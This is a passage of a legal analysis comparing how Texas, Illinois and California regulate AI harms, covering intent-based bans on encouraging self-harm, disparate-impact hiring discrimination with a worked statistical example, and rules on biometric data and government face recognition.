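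A court would probably resist this reading. TRAIGA's 60-day cure period would have little purpose if a company could escape liability just by learning of the problem. The protection also fits oddly with a ban on intentional conduct, because people usually know what they intend without testing. It makes the most sense for a large organization in which managers learn what a rogue team has done.

Prosecutors and plaintiffs can plead knowledge more easily under other laws. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI "knowingly released" ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. That allegation suits a deception case, which concerns what the company knew and told the public, but a case under section 552.052 would also have to show what the company was trying to achieve.

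### What design documents can prove

Few companies would state in writing that they intend to encourage suicide, so the state would usually have to infer intent from how they built the product. Courts routinely infer intent from circumstances, and TRAIGA does not prevent this.

The best evidence of intent would be the instructions a company gives a chatbot before each conversation. An instruction for a character to urge users to act on violent thoughts is close to a direct statement of the company's aim. Training records are often more ambiguous. Rewarding a model for long conversations proves that the company wanted engagement, while rewarding it specifically for replies that endorse self-harm would be much stronger evidence of harmful intent. Test results and internal warnings mostly show what the company knew, but they become better evidence of intent when combined with a decision, such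 as removing a working safeguard because it stopped the chatbot from encouraging risky behavior.

The attorney general can demand some of this material after a complaint through the state's online form. The list in section 552.103 includes a system's purpose and intended use, the metrics used to evaluate it, its known limitations and its safeguards after release. The metrics may be the most revealing item, because they show what a company was optimizing for. For four of the items, including purpose and safeguards, the company only has to supply a "high-level description", which its lawyers can write after the event. The House committee had removed that qualifier, but the enacted text includes it. The list ends with any other documentation "reasonably necessary" for the investigation. The attorney general would have to rely on that provision to get internal messages and training records.

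It may also be unclear whose intent counts within a company. One engineer might design a harmful character without managers knowing. TRAIGA has no rule for this, so courts would have to apply general principles on when an employee's state of mind counts as the employer's. A chatbot's own behavior cannot supply the intent, even if it pursues a line of persuasion over many messages, because the ban applies to a "person" who develops or deploys the system.

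### California's bar on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) instead limits the defenses available in lawsuits over harm from AI. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, connects it to cases in which AI "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

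AB 316 creates no new right to sue. In the example, the teenager's family would still have to bring and prove a claim such as negligence. The company could still argue that the death had other causes, that it could not have foreseen the chatbot's messages, or that someone else was partly at fault. AB 316 expressly allows causation arguments like OpenAI's in *Raine*.

The exception for foreseeability could undo much of the rule. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers cannot foresee, and courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. A company barred from arguing that the AI acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do, which is often the same argument. The claim about prediction is easier to test, though,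 because a family can answer it with earlier complaints, test results or published research.

Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right and helps explain why the bill became uncontroversial. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* lists the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents. CAI (2025), an advocacy group at the University of San Diego, wrote in a letter that Senate amendments had removed the opposition by September 2025, and that the bill only clarified what even opponents agreed the law should be.

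A rule like AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously, would not help much in Texas. A company accused under section 552.052 can simply deny that it intended the harm, and the state then has to prove that it did. The rule matters in lawsuits about carelessness or defective products, which do not require proof of intent.

### The argument for intent standards

Supporters of intent standards can make three arguments, about certainty, innovation and free speech.

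**Certainty.** It is largely true, especially for general-purpose models, that a company knows its own purposes but cannot know everything its model will output. The objection is that companies can often foresee kinds of output even when they cannot foresee particular messages. After the lawsuits of 2025, for example, makers of companion chatbots could foresee that some users would talk about suicide.

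The claim that a rule about purposes is easier to obey with confidence is weaker, because a company has to predict what a court will infer from its documents, and TRAIGA does not define intent. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) reports that critics feared legal uncertainty unless lawmakers clarified some of the bill's language. A company can be more certain that it complies with SB 243's crisis referral requirement, since an engineer can check whether the message appears. Intent standards do offer certainty to the large majority of companies, whose purposes are clearly not harmful.

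**Room to innovate.** One argument for requiring intent is that liability for unintended harm makes companies withdraw or weaken useful products. Small firms in particular may be unable to afford a lawsuit over a rare failure. Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored Texas HB 149, told NY1 (2025) that protecting innovation while addressing AI's risks had been "a delicate balancing act." But a state can also impose specific duties, as California did, and a hotline message costs far less than open-ended liability. The Texas bill drew criticism even with an intent standard. Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* describes the group's concern that the bill would create barriers to innovation, and its advice to vote against it without substantial changes. That concern seems exaggerated for these bans, which require nothing of a company with lawful purposes.

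Negligence claims, product liability claims and bad publicity already give companies a reason to prevent accidental harm. If those pressures are not enough, the intent bans do not cover the most likely kind of harm, because companies are much more likely to neglect a suicidal user than to target one. It is also unclear what the bans add if the pressures are enough, since Texas already makes it a crime to help someone attempt suicide with the intent to promote it. Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, praised the bill in the Texas Tribune's report for focusing on "real harms". The harms are real, but the intent requirement excludes most of the ways an ordinary company would cause them.

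TRAIGA bars courts from reading its bans as imposing requirements that adversely affect free speech. Some argue that a chatbot's output is protected speech, or at least that restricting it burdens the speech of developers and users. Others disagree because no human chooses the words of a particular reply, but a legislature still has good reason to be careful.

*Requiring intent makes a ban on encouragement more likely to survive in court.* In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A ban on accidentally encouraging crime would probably fail that test.

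But the test also requires that the crime be imminent and likely. Section 552.052 requires neither, so as written it would cover a chatbot built to encourage people to block a road in a protest next month. New Hampshire's law is safer on this point because it includes the word "imminently." The suicide ban may also be struck down, even though it requires intent. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a state law's ban on intentionally encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting one.

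SB 243 also has a free speech problem, because the protocol it requires must prevent a category of content. Its disclosure and referral duties are probably easier to defend, since they mostly require companies to give users short, factual information.

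## Discrimination by intent and discrimination by effect

US law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. It requires intent but not hostility, so an employer who bars women from a warehouse job to protect their backs is still discriminating. It also includes adopting a neutral-looking rule to exclude a group. *Disparate impact* means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

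TRAIGA bans only intentional discrimination, while HB 3773 and California's employment regulations also cover discriminatory effects. The difference matters for AI because software that learns from past decisions can disadvantage a group without anyone intending or noticing it.

The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Court held them unlawful regardless of the company's intent. Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

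*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes a federal disparate-impact case as having up to three steps. The worker first shows that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then raise the defense of business necessity, arguing that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If this defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

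### Texas's intent rule

Section 552.056 of TRAIGA forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a ..." Under the same section, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to ..."

TRAIGA's ban on discrimination requires "the intent" to discriminate, not the "sole intent" that the law requires for impairing constitutional rights. Building a hiring tool to rank real skills and also to screen out Muslims would therefore violate it. The discrimination must also break another state or federal law, so the ban mostly gives the attorney general a new way to punish conduct that was already illegal. Its main addition is to cover developers, so a vendor that builds a tool to help employers discriminate is liable under TRAIGA even if older employment laws, which mainly regulate employers, do not cover the vendor.

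The words "by itself" allow the state to use a disparity as part of its case. Federal courts already infer intent from a disparity combined with other evidence, such as a suspicious sequence of events or a departure from normal procedure. Suppose a vendor tested two equally accurate versions of a tool and released the one that rejected more women. The attorney general could present the disparity along with the test records, and a court might well find intent.

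Knowing about a disparity is probably not enough to prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans that overwhelmingly favored men. It held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of that harm. If Texas courts follow *Feeney*, an employer that learns its tool disadvantages Black applicants and keeps using it because it is cheap would not violate section 552.056.

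### Illinois's effect rule

HB 3773 makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI with "the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination on the basis of protected classes." The rule covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, renewal of employment, selection for training or apprenticeship, discharge, discipline, tenure, and the terms and conditions of employment.

An employer could argue for a narrower reading, in which "discrimination on the basis of" a trait still means different treatment because of the trait, and the word "effect" only prevents employers from blaming the software. The rule would then cover a tool that subtracts points for the word "women's" on a résumé, but not one that merely selects fewer women.

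The broader reading is more likely. The same statute's rule on workplace languages forbids a restriction that "has the effect of prohibiting a language from being spoken" in conversations unrelated to work. That rule clearly concerns results. The Illinois Department of Human Rights also says HB 3773 requires employers to ensure that their systems do not "result in discrimination".

Whether an employer can defend a disparity by proving business necessity is a harder question. The AI subdivision contains no such defense, and SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, calls the rule a "blanket ban" in *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*. The pregnancy provisions of the Illinois General Assembly's act let employers request medical documents if the request is "job-related and consistent with business necessity", and the absence of similar language from the AI subdivision is evidence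 against a defense.

Even so, Illinois courts would probably allow some version of the defense. They often look to federal law when they interpret the state's act. Without a defense, the rule could also prohibit AI that checks whether applicants for a nursing job are licensed, if one group held fewer licenses. But until a court decides, employers can't rely on the defense. The state's draft rules would not have settled the question either, because the Illinois Department of Human Rights wrote the AI sections to implement the duty to notify workers.

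### The ban on zip codes as proxies

HB 3773 separately forbids employers to use zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes". Many American neighborhoods are segregated, so a zip code can reveal much about an applicant's likely race. An earlier version of the bill, on LegiScan's *IL HB3773* page, barred employers that used predictive analytics from considering an applicant's race, or zip code as a proxy for race, to reject the applicant. The final law extends the zip code rule to every protected class.

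Employment lawyer B. Stephanie Siegmann told Law360 that this was the first such law she knew of and called it "somewhat revolutionary". Law360 took the rule to mean that an AI tool can't consider zip codes when screening résumés, but the text bans only the use of zip codes "as a proxy". A delivery company that uses zip codes to assign drivers to nearby routes is probably not using them as a proxy.

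It is unclear whether a proxy has to be deliberate. If it does, the ban adds little, because using zip codes to exclude a racial group was already disparate treatment. The ban does more if it also covers zip codes that substitute for race in a model, whatever the employer intended. That broader reading fits better with the effect rule in the same sentence of the statute, but a court could reasonably disagree.

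Either way, employers can easily avoid the ban. An employer could replace the zip code with a street address, a neighborhood name or the distance to the office, and the tool might work almost as before. Mondaq's *California Adopts New Rules Expanding the FEHA's Reach to AI Tool Developers* lists other proxies identified by a former chief analyst of the federal employment agency, including first names, alma maters, credit history and hobbies. In Illinois, an applicant harmed by one of these proxies would have to rely on the rule against discrimination by effect.

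### California's regulations and bias testing

California's rules, in force since October 1, 2025, specify much of what HB 3773 leaves undefined. An automated tool with an adverse impact on a protected group is lawful only if the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. To meet the business necessity test, the practice must be necessary to run the business safely and efficiently. Even then, it may be unlawful if an equally good alternative would do less harm.

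The California Civil Rights Council defines a proxy as a "characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". This definition does not mention purpose, and it covers alma maters and first names as well as zip codes. The rules forbid using a proxy only if it discriminates, and the employer can raise any available defense.

The rules do not require employers to test their tools for bias, but they make "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing" relevant both to a discrimination claim and to the defense. The quality, scope and recency of the tests are also relevant, as are the results and what the employer did in response. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* calls this a backdoor mandate in its title. That is fair for a large employer, whose failure to test would look bad in court, but perhaps too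 strong for a small business that uses a simple tool.

Testing can also hurt an employer, because finding a disparity and doing nothing creates evidence against the company. An employer that never tests can at least say it did not know. The rules reduce this incentive to avoid testing by taking a lack of testing into account too. They also require employers to keep relevant records for four years, including the tool's input and output data.

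Some provisions deal with particular tools. Software that ranks applicants by available hours may disadvantage people because of religion, disability or a medical condition. If the software has an adverse impact, the employer must show business necessity and give applicants a way to ask for an accommodation. A puzzle or game that reveals a disability may count as an illegal medical inquiry, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).

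Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reports that council members said the rules adapt existing law rather than create new law. This seems right for the core rule, because California employers were already liable for hiring tests with an unjustified adverse impact. The council mainly made clear that hiring software counts as a test.

### A résumé tool that nobody meant to be biased

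Suppose an employer with 100 workers uses an AI tool to choose which applicants to interview. The tool was trained on the employer's past hires and uses zip code as an input. Although nobody intended a gap, it selects 60 of 200 applicants (30%) from one racial group and 36 of 200 (18%) from another.

The usual first test comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under them, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 18 / 30 = 0.60, below the 0.80 threshold. The tool would have had to select 48 people from the second group, 12 more than it did, to reach 0.80.

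The next question is whether chance could explain the gap. Overall, the tool selected 96 of 400 applicants, or 24%. If both groups really had that same chance of selection, the standard error of the difference between their rates would be

√(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043.

The actual difference is 0.12, which is about 2.8 standard errors. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in 200. Courts often treat a difference of two or three standard errors as significant.

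The two tests can give different results. If each group had only 20 applicants and the tool selected 6 from one and 4 from the other, the ratio would fail at 0.67, but the z-score (the number of standard errors) would be only about 0.7. With 2,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 60% and 50%, the ratio would pass at 0.83, but the z-score would exceed 6. In the original example, both tests indicate a real disparity, though neither shows its cause.

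| Law | The gap in interviews | The zip codes |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIGA | No violation without other evidence of intent | Matter only if someone chose them to exclude the group |
| HB 3773 | Probable violation, with no defense in the text | Possible separate violation |
| California's regulations | Violation unless the employer proves business necessity | A proxy if they correlate closely with race |
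| Title VII and the Texas Labor Code | Violation unless the employer proves business necessity | No special rule |

**Under TRAIGA**, the employer and the vendor are probably not liable. That would change if, for example, the attorney general found a message from a manager asking for zip codes to "keep the applicant pool the way it is".

But Texas employers must also comply with Section 21.122 of the Texas Labor Code, which has long prohibited employment practices with a disparate impact based on traits such as race and sex, unless the employer shows business necessity. TRAIGA's sentence on disparate impact begins "For purposes of this section", so it does not change the older law. Title VII also applies and, like the Labor Code provision, generally covers employers with at least 15 workers. A rejected applicant in Dallas may therefore have a good disparate-impact case without relying on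 TRAIGA.

**In Illinois**, the employer has probably violated the effect rule, assuming the law protects applicants as well as current employees. To avoid liability, it would have to persuade the Human Rights Commission or a court to recognize a business necessity defense and then prove it. Using zip codes could be a separate violation even if the interview rates were equal. An employer that claims it used zip codes only to measure commuting time would have to explain why it did not measure commuting time directly.

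HB 3773 could matter even more if the groups differed by age. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois held in 2019 that outside job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HB 3773 uses Illinois's list of protected classes, which includes age, so it may fill that gap.

**In California**, the employer must justify the tool. Its case would be very weak if it had never tested for bias, and stronger if it had tested recently, removed the zip codes, and shown that the remaining inputs predict how well people do the job. Removing the zip codes might not close the gap, because other inputs may carry much of the same information, so the employer would have to test again.

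### The case from hidden proxies

The main argument for effect liability is that an intent rule misses most of the harm AI is likely to do. A model trained on a biased manager's choices can copy the bias without recording the manager's reasons. Deleting race from the data does not reliably help, because the model can partly infer race from addresses, schools and hobbies. The California Civil Rights Council gives the example of a hiring tool that rejects women because it mimics a company's mostly male workforce. Such a tool can discriminate even if no one at the company or the vendor intended it to.

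Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, makes a related argument in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. She thinks the legal test for any screening device should be whether it measures what the job requires. Employers can find this out by testing the tool, even if they can't explain how it works.

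An input that correlates with race or sex can still be legitimate. Holding a commercial driver's license may correlate with sex, but a trucking company needs to ask about it. A disparity may also come from something other than the tool, such as a recruiting campaign that brought in many unqualified applicants from one group. These are good reasons to require proof that the tool caused the disparity and to let employers justify it, but they don't support requiring proof of intent, because an intent rule would also protect a tool whose proxies have no connection to the job.

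### Business necessity and the pressure to hire by numbers

Opponents worry that employers will avoid lawsuits by quietly hiring to match the population. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, took up this argument in an opinion of June 9, 2026, and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office called the commission's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate".

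The worry has some basis, because proving that a test predicts job performance can require an expensive study, and a small company may find it cheaper to adjust its numbers. But other rules make this risky. Title VII does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and since 1991 it has expressly forbidden employers to change test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city could not discard a firefighter promotion exam because of its racial results without strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. TRAIGA could also apply, because a vendor that secretly added points for one race to close a gap would be discriminating intentionally.

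The business necessity defense is meant to protect employers who have good reasons for their practices. The Office of Legal Counsel would make it very easy to satisfy. According to Knappenberger's summary, an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that practices are job-related. The résumé tool in the example would almost certainly pass, since choosing people who live nearby is convenient. With a defense this easy to meet, disparate impact law would prohibit little beyond practices that make no sense.

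The opinion is also difficult to reconcile with the statute. It requires workers to prove that a practice is unreasonable, the National Law Review reports. But the 1991 amendments to Title VII require the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and they define that word to include the burden of persuasion. Congress passed the amendments largely to overturn *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision that had put the burden on workers.

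### Does correcting for impact make a tool less accurate?

Another objection is that an accurate tool may still produce a disparity, and forcing it to change would make it less accurate. The federal government has used a version of this claim, about AI's "truthful outputs", to justify overriding state laws.

The example shows when the objection holds. Suppose exactly 60 applicants in the first group and 36 in the second are qualified, and the tool selects all of them and nobody else. It makes no mistakes, but its ratio is still 0.60. To reach 0.80, the employer would have to interview 12 unqualified people from the second group or turn away 15 qualified people from the first. Either change makes the tool less accurate.

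Now suppose that 60 applicants in *each* group are qualified, and that the tool selects all 60 in the first group but only 36 in the second. Adding the 24 qualified people it missed would close the gap and make the tool more accurate. The interview numbers are the same in both cases, so a court can't determine from the disparity alone which case it has.

This is a strong argument for a business necessity defense, and for making the employer prove it. The employer and its vendor have the training data and performance records, while a rejected applicant usually has only a form email. The records are imperfect because they cover only the people the employer hired, and supervisors' ratings may be biased. A tool can be very accurate at predicting whom managers liked without being accurate about who would do the job well.

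The objection therefore fails against California's rule, because an accurate and necessary tool can be lawful there even if it produces a disparity. The objection is much stronger against HB 3773 if courts read that law as allowing no such defense. Liability for discriminatory effects seems right for hiring tools as long as employers have a real chance to justify using them, and Illinois would improve its law by adding that defense to its text.

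### The federal retreat since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing the EEOC and other federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Title VII stayed the same, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But in September 2025 the EEOC began closing complaints that relied only on disparate impact, leaving workers to bring those cases to court themselves.

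The Office of Legal Counsel went further in its opinion and challenged the legal theory itself, arguing that disparate-impact liability properly covers only practices that reflect a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". This would make the doctrine an indirect way of proving intent. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. Private and state-law claims survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

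Other agencies made similar changes over the following months:

- On June 30, the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers.
- In July, the Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule for schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
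- On July 31, the federal government's personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules. The law firm NT Lakis expects little practical effect on private employers.
- In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its version of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths test. The plan went to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. California would probably keep the test even then, because its regulations adopt the guidelines as state law and cite the 1978 version.

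In July the EEOC (2026) made a less conspicuous proposal that may matter as much: to stop collecting employers' reports on the demographics of their workforces. Calculating a ratio such as 0.60 requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. California is better prepared for this change than most states because it requires employers to record each applicant's race, sex and national origin, and requires those with at least 100 workers to file or keep a state workforce report. Many of those larger employers may have relied on a provision that lets them use the federal report instead, so they would have to prepare the state report if the federal one ends.

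### What the states can still do

The retreat makes state agencies more important because they can investigate at public expense when the EEOC won't. Illinois and California have rules against discriminatory effects written specifically for automated tools. Texas has such a rule in its general employment law, but its AI act gives the attorney general no power over unintended disparities. Workers in all three states can still sue under federal law, but doing so alone is harder because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the tool treated other applicants.

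State rules against discrimination by effect could still be vulnerable in court. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds states as well as the federal government. If judges accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's argument against the federal guidelines, employers could therefore use it against state rules. California's regulations would be easier to defend than HB 3773, because their business necessity defense reduces the pressure to hire by race.

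A pending Supreme Court case may also affect what counts as intent. On October 19, 2026, the Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Parents allege that the district designed its race-neutral policy to disadvantage Asian American students. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that a lower court dismissed the case because these students were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The Court will consider whether people who claim that such a policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect employment law.

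The Court's decision could matter especially in Texas. Under TRAIGA, a disparity is not sufficient to prove intent, and the Court will decide whether a disparity is necessary. If it is not, an employer that reworks a hiring tool to help one racial group could face a claim of intentional discrimination even if the new interview rates are equal. Because TRAIGA's ban depends on violations of other state or federal law, a change in the federal meaning of discrimination could change what the Texas attorney general can prosecute.

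## Face and voice data, and social scoring by government

TRAIGA's bans on encouraging harm and on discrimination depend on what a company intended, but its rules on biometric data (body measurements that can identify a person) depend mostly on what a system is for. Private companies must follow an older Texas law, which TRAIGA loosened for AI developers, while government bodies must follow two new sections, 552.053 on social scoring and 552.054 on identifying people.

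### The older law and pictures online

Section 503.001 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, in force since 2009, covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and records of hand or face geometry. A company that captures one of these for a "commercial purpose" must first inform the person and get consent, though not necessarily in writing. It may sell or disclose the identifier in only four situations, must protect it with reasonable care, and must generally destroy it within a year after the reason for collecting it ends. The law does not define "commercial purpose", and Frost Brown Todd's *New Texas AI Law Affects Collection and Use of Biometric Identifiers* says it is prudent to assume that any business purpose counts.

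In 2022 the attorney general sued Facebook over software that suggested whom to tag in photos, and Google over its collection of face geometry and voiceprints. The state alleged that both companies also used the data to train their recognition models (Holland & Knight, 2022). Facebook's owner, Meta, settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion.

TRAIGA added a rule that a company cannot claim notice and consent "based solely on the existence" of a public picture online, unless the person shown made it public. If someone posts a group photo, that does not count as consent from the other people in it.

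The legal effect of posting your own picture is less clear. The law firm Alston & Bird thinks the change exempts identifiers that people made public themselves from notice and consent. A narrower reading is that the company must still show that the person knew about the capture, since people don't learn from uploading a selfie that a stranger will measure their face. The bill's history supports the firm's reading, because the version described by the Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency had no exception for self-published pictures. The legislature added it later and presumably wanted it to have some effect. A company that collects pictures in bulk would still struggle to use the exception, because it rarely knows whether the uploader is the person shown.

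### Training, security and later uses

Section 503.001 no longer applies to the "training, processing, or storage of biometric identifiers" involved in making or offering AI, unless someone uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". This exemption would probably not have helped Facebook in 2022, because tagging software identifies people.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3755* (2025), an earlier bill by TRAIGA's sponsor, exempted training unless a company did it for identification. Under the enacted law, the exemption depends on how the system is used. A developer may therefore still be exempt if it has trained a face recognition model but not yet used or released it. Because the text is not limited to the developer's own use, a developer that trained a model for something else could lose the exemption if a customer turns it into an identification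 tool.

The exemption does not mention "capture", the act that requires consent. The attorney general could argue that a developer still needs consent to collect face geometry and is exempt only afterwards. Alston & Bird reads the exemption as covering the notice and consent requirements, which seems more likely to be right because Texas's consumer privacy law defines "processing" to include collection, and a training exemption that left out collection would be of little use to most developers. But section 503.001 treats capture and storage as separate acts, so a developer can't be sure until a court decides.

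Exempting storage is harder to justify, since it also removes the duties to protect and destroy the data. When the Illinois legislature passed its biometric law in 2008, it warned that people can change a stolen social security number but not their bodies. A stolen faceprint is just as dangerous if the company collected it to train an image generator.

Part of TRAIGA covers data that a company collects for one purpose and later uses for another. For example, a company might measure faces to train software that animates avatars, then sell the measurements to a cosmetics firm. If identifiers captured for training are later put to a commercial use that is not exempt, subsection (f) applies the rules on possession and destruction. Those rules include limits on sale, so the company would probably be breaking the law. The Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings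 Needed Clarity* (2025) says that notice and consent requirements also return, but subsection (f) mentions neither. Their return is clear only if the system identifies people.

Another exemption covers AI developed or deployed to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, harassment, security incidents or "any other illegal activity". A store can now scan every shopper's face for known shoplifters without telling anyone, and section 503.001 sets no deadline for deleting the scans. If the store also uses face recognition to greet frequent customers, it needs their consent for that.

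The Security Industry Association, a trade group, says some companies had kept security products out of Texas because they were unsure whether the consent rule applied. The complaint is reasonable, because a shoplifter will not agree to a face scan. But the exemption goes further than it needs to, because a store could protect its scans and delete them on time without making the system less useful.

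### Limits on government face recognition

Section 552.054 of TRAIGA bars governmental entities (most state and local bodies) from developing or deploying AI to identify a specific person without consent. The ban covers identification using either "biometric data" or images and other media gathered from the internet or another public source. It applies if the gathering would infringe the person's legal rights.

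The definition of biometric data excludes photographs, video and audio recordings, and anything generated from them. Face recognition almost always starts with a photograph or a video frame, so a faceprint that a police department uses is usually not biometric data, even though section 503.001 treats a faceprint that a private company makes as a biometric identifier. The definition lists voiceprints as biometric data, but software usually makes them from recordings, which the definition excludes. The ban still covers fingerprints and iris scans, although an agency could argue that an optical scanner also takes a digital photograph.

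The wording matches the definition in Texas's 2023 consumer privacy law, but in a section about government identification it excludes the most important technology from half of the ban.

The words "gathering of images or other media" do not depend on the definition of biometric data, so they still cover a face search that uses pictures from social media. They do not cover a search of driver's license photos, mugshots or body-camera footage, because the government already holds those. A city's own street cameras are probably not a "publicly available source" either, unless the city publishes the footage.

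The remaining prohibition is weak because the gathering must also infringe a legal right. Courts have generally not found a constitutional right to privacy in pictures that people publish openly. Police would infringe a right if they broke into a private account, or perhaps if they collected protesters' pictures to punish them for their speech, but other law already forbids both. The condition also applies only to the gathering, so a department that lawfully collects public pictures of a rally and then identifies everyone in them might not violate section 552.054.

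The Security Industry Association reads the condition about rights as limiting the whole ban. Grammatically, "the gathering" could refer only to images, and any AI identification from biometric data would then require consent. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that, because police would need a suspect's permission to run an AI fingerprint match.

The March 2025 version of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* also covered systems that would "chill" a right, which might have included the rally. It applied only to systems designed to constrain civil liberties, and it had no exclusion for photographs. The House committee's version dropped the design requirement and added the exclusion.

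### Social scoring

Section 552.053 bans governmental entities from using AI to rate people on their social behavior or personal characteristics, if the intent is to assign a "social score" or something similar. The ban applies only if the score leads, or may lead, to at least one of these results:

- worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the behavior was observed;
- worse treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behavior;
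- infringement of a legal right.

The March 2025 version required all three results, which would have made violations rare. The intent requirement is also easier to meet here than in TRAIGA's other bans, since the state only has to prove that the agency meant to produce the score, not that it meant to harm anyone. The main uncertainty is what counts as a social score, because the act does not define the term.

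### Consent rules in Illinois and California

Illinois has the stricter biometric law. Its *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) covers nearly the same identifiers as section 503.001 but has no exemption for AI training or security. California mainly relies on its general consumer privacy act, which applies to businesses above certain size thresholds.

| | Texas, section 503.001 | Illinois, BIPA | California, consumer privacy act |
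|---|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Notice and consent in any form | Written notice of purpose and duration, and a written release | Notice, but generally no consent from adults |
| Picture the person published | Probably counts as consent | Does not replace a written release | Biometric data taken without the person's knowledge stays protected |
| AI training | Exempt unless the system identifies people | No exemption | No exemption |
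| Security | Exempt if the system is AI | No general exemption | Exceptions to some rights |
| Sale | Banned, with four exceptions | Banned, even with consent | Allowed unless the person opts out |
| Deletion | Within a year after the purpose ends | When the purpose is met or three years after the last contact, whichever is first | On request, with exceptions |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | The injured person | State officials; individuals only over some data breaches |

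BIPA excludes photographs but covers a "scan of hand or face geometry", and courts have generally applied it to scans made from photographs. Plaintiffs still have to show that a company collected data the law covers. In April 2026, a judge dismissed a case over a photo-sharing service at university events because the complaint did not adequately allege this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). In June, another judge let a voiceprint case against Meta continue. Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*, reports a factual dispute over whether Meta's systems could identify users by their voices.

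Damages under BIPA are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or actual damages if higher. Since 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person in the same way owes that person at most one recovery. In April 2026, a federal appeals court applied this limit to pending cases, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains. The limit greatly reduces the damages for one employee's daily fingerprint scans, but damages can still be enormous in a case that covers millions of people.

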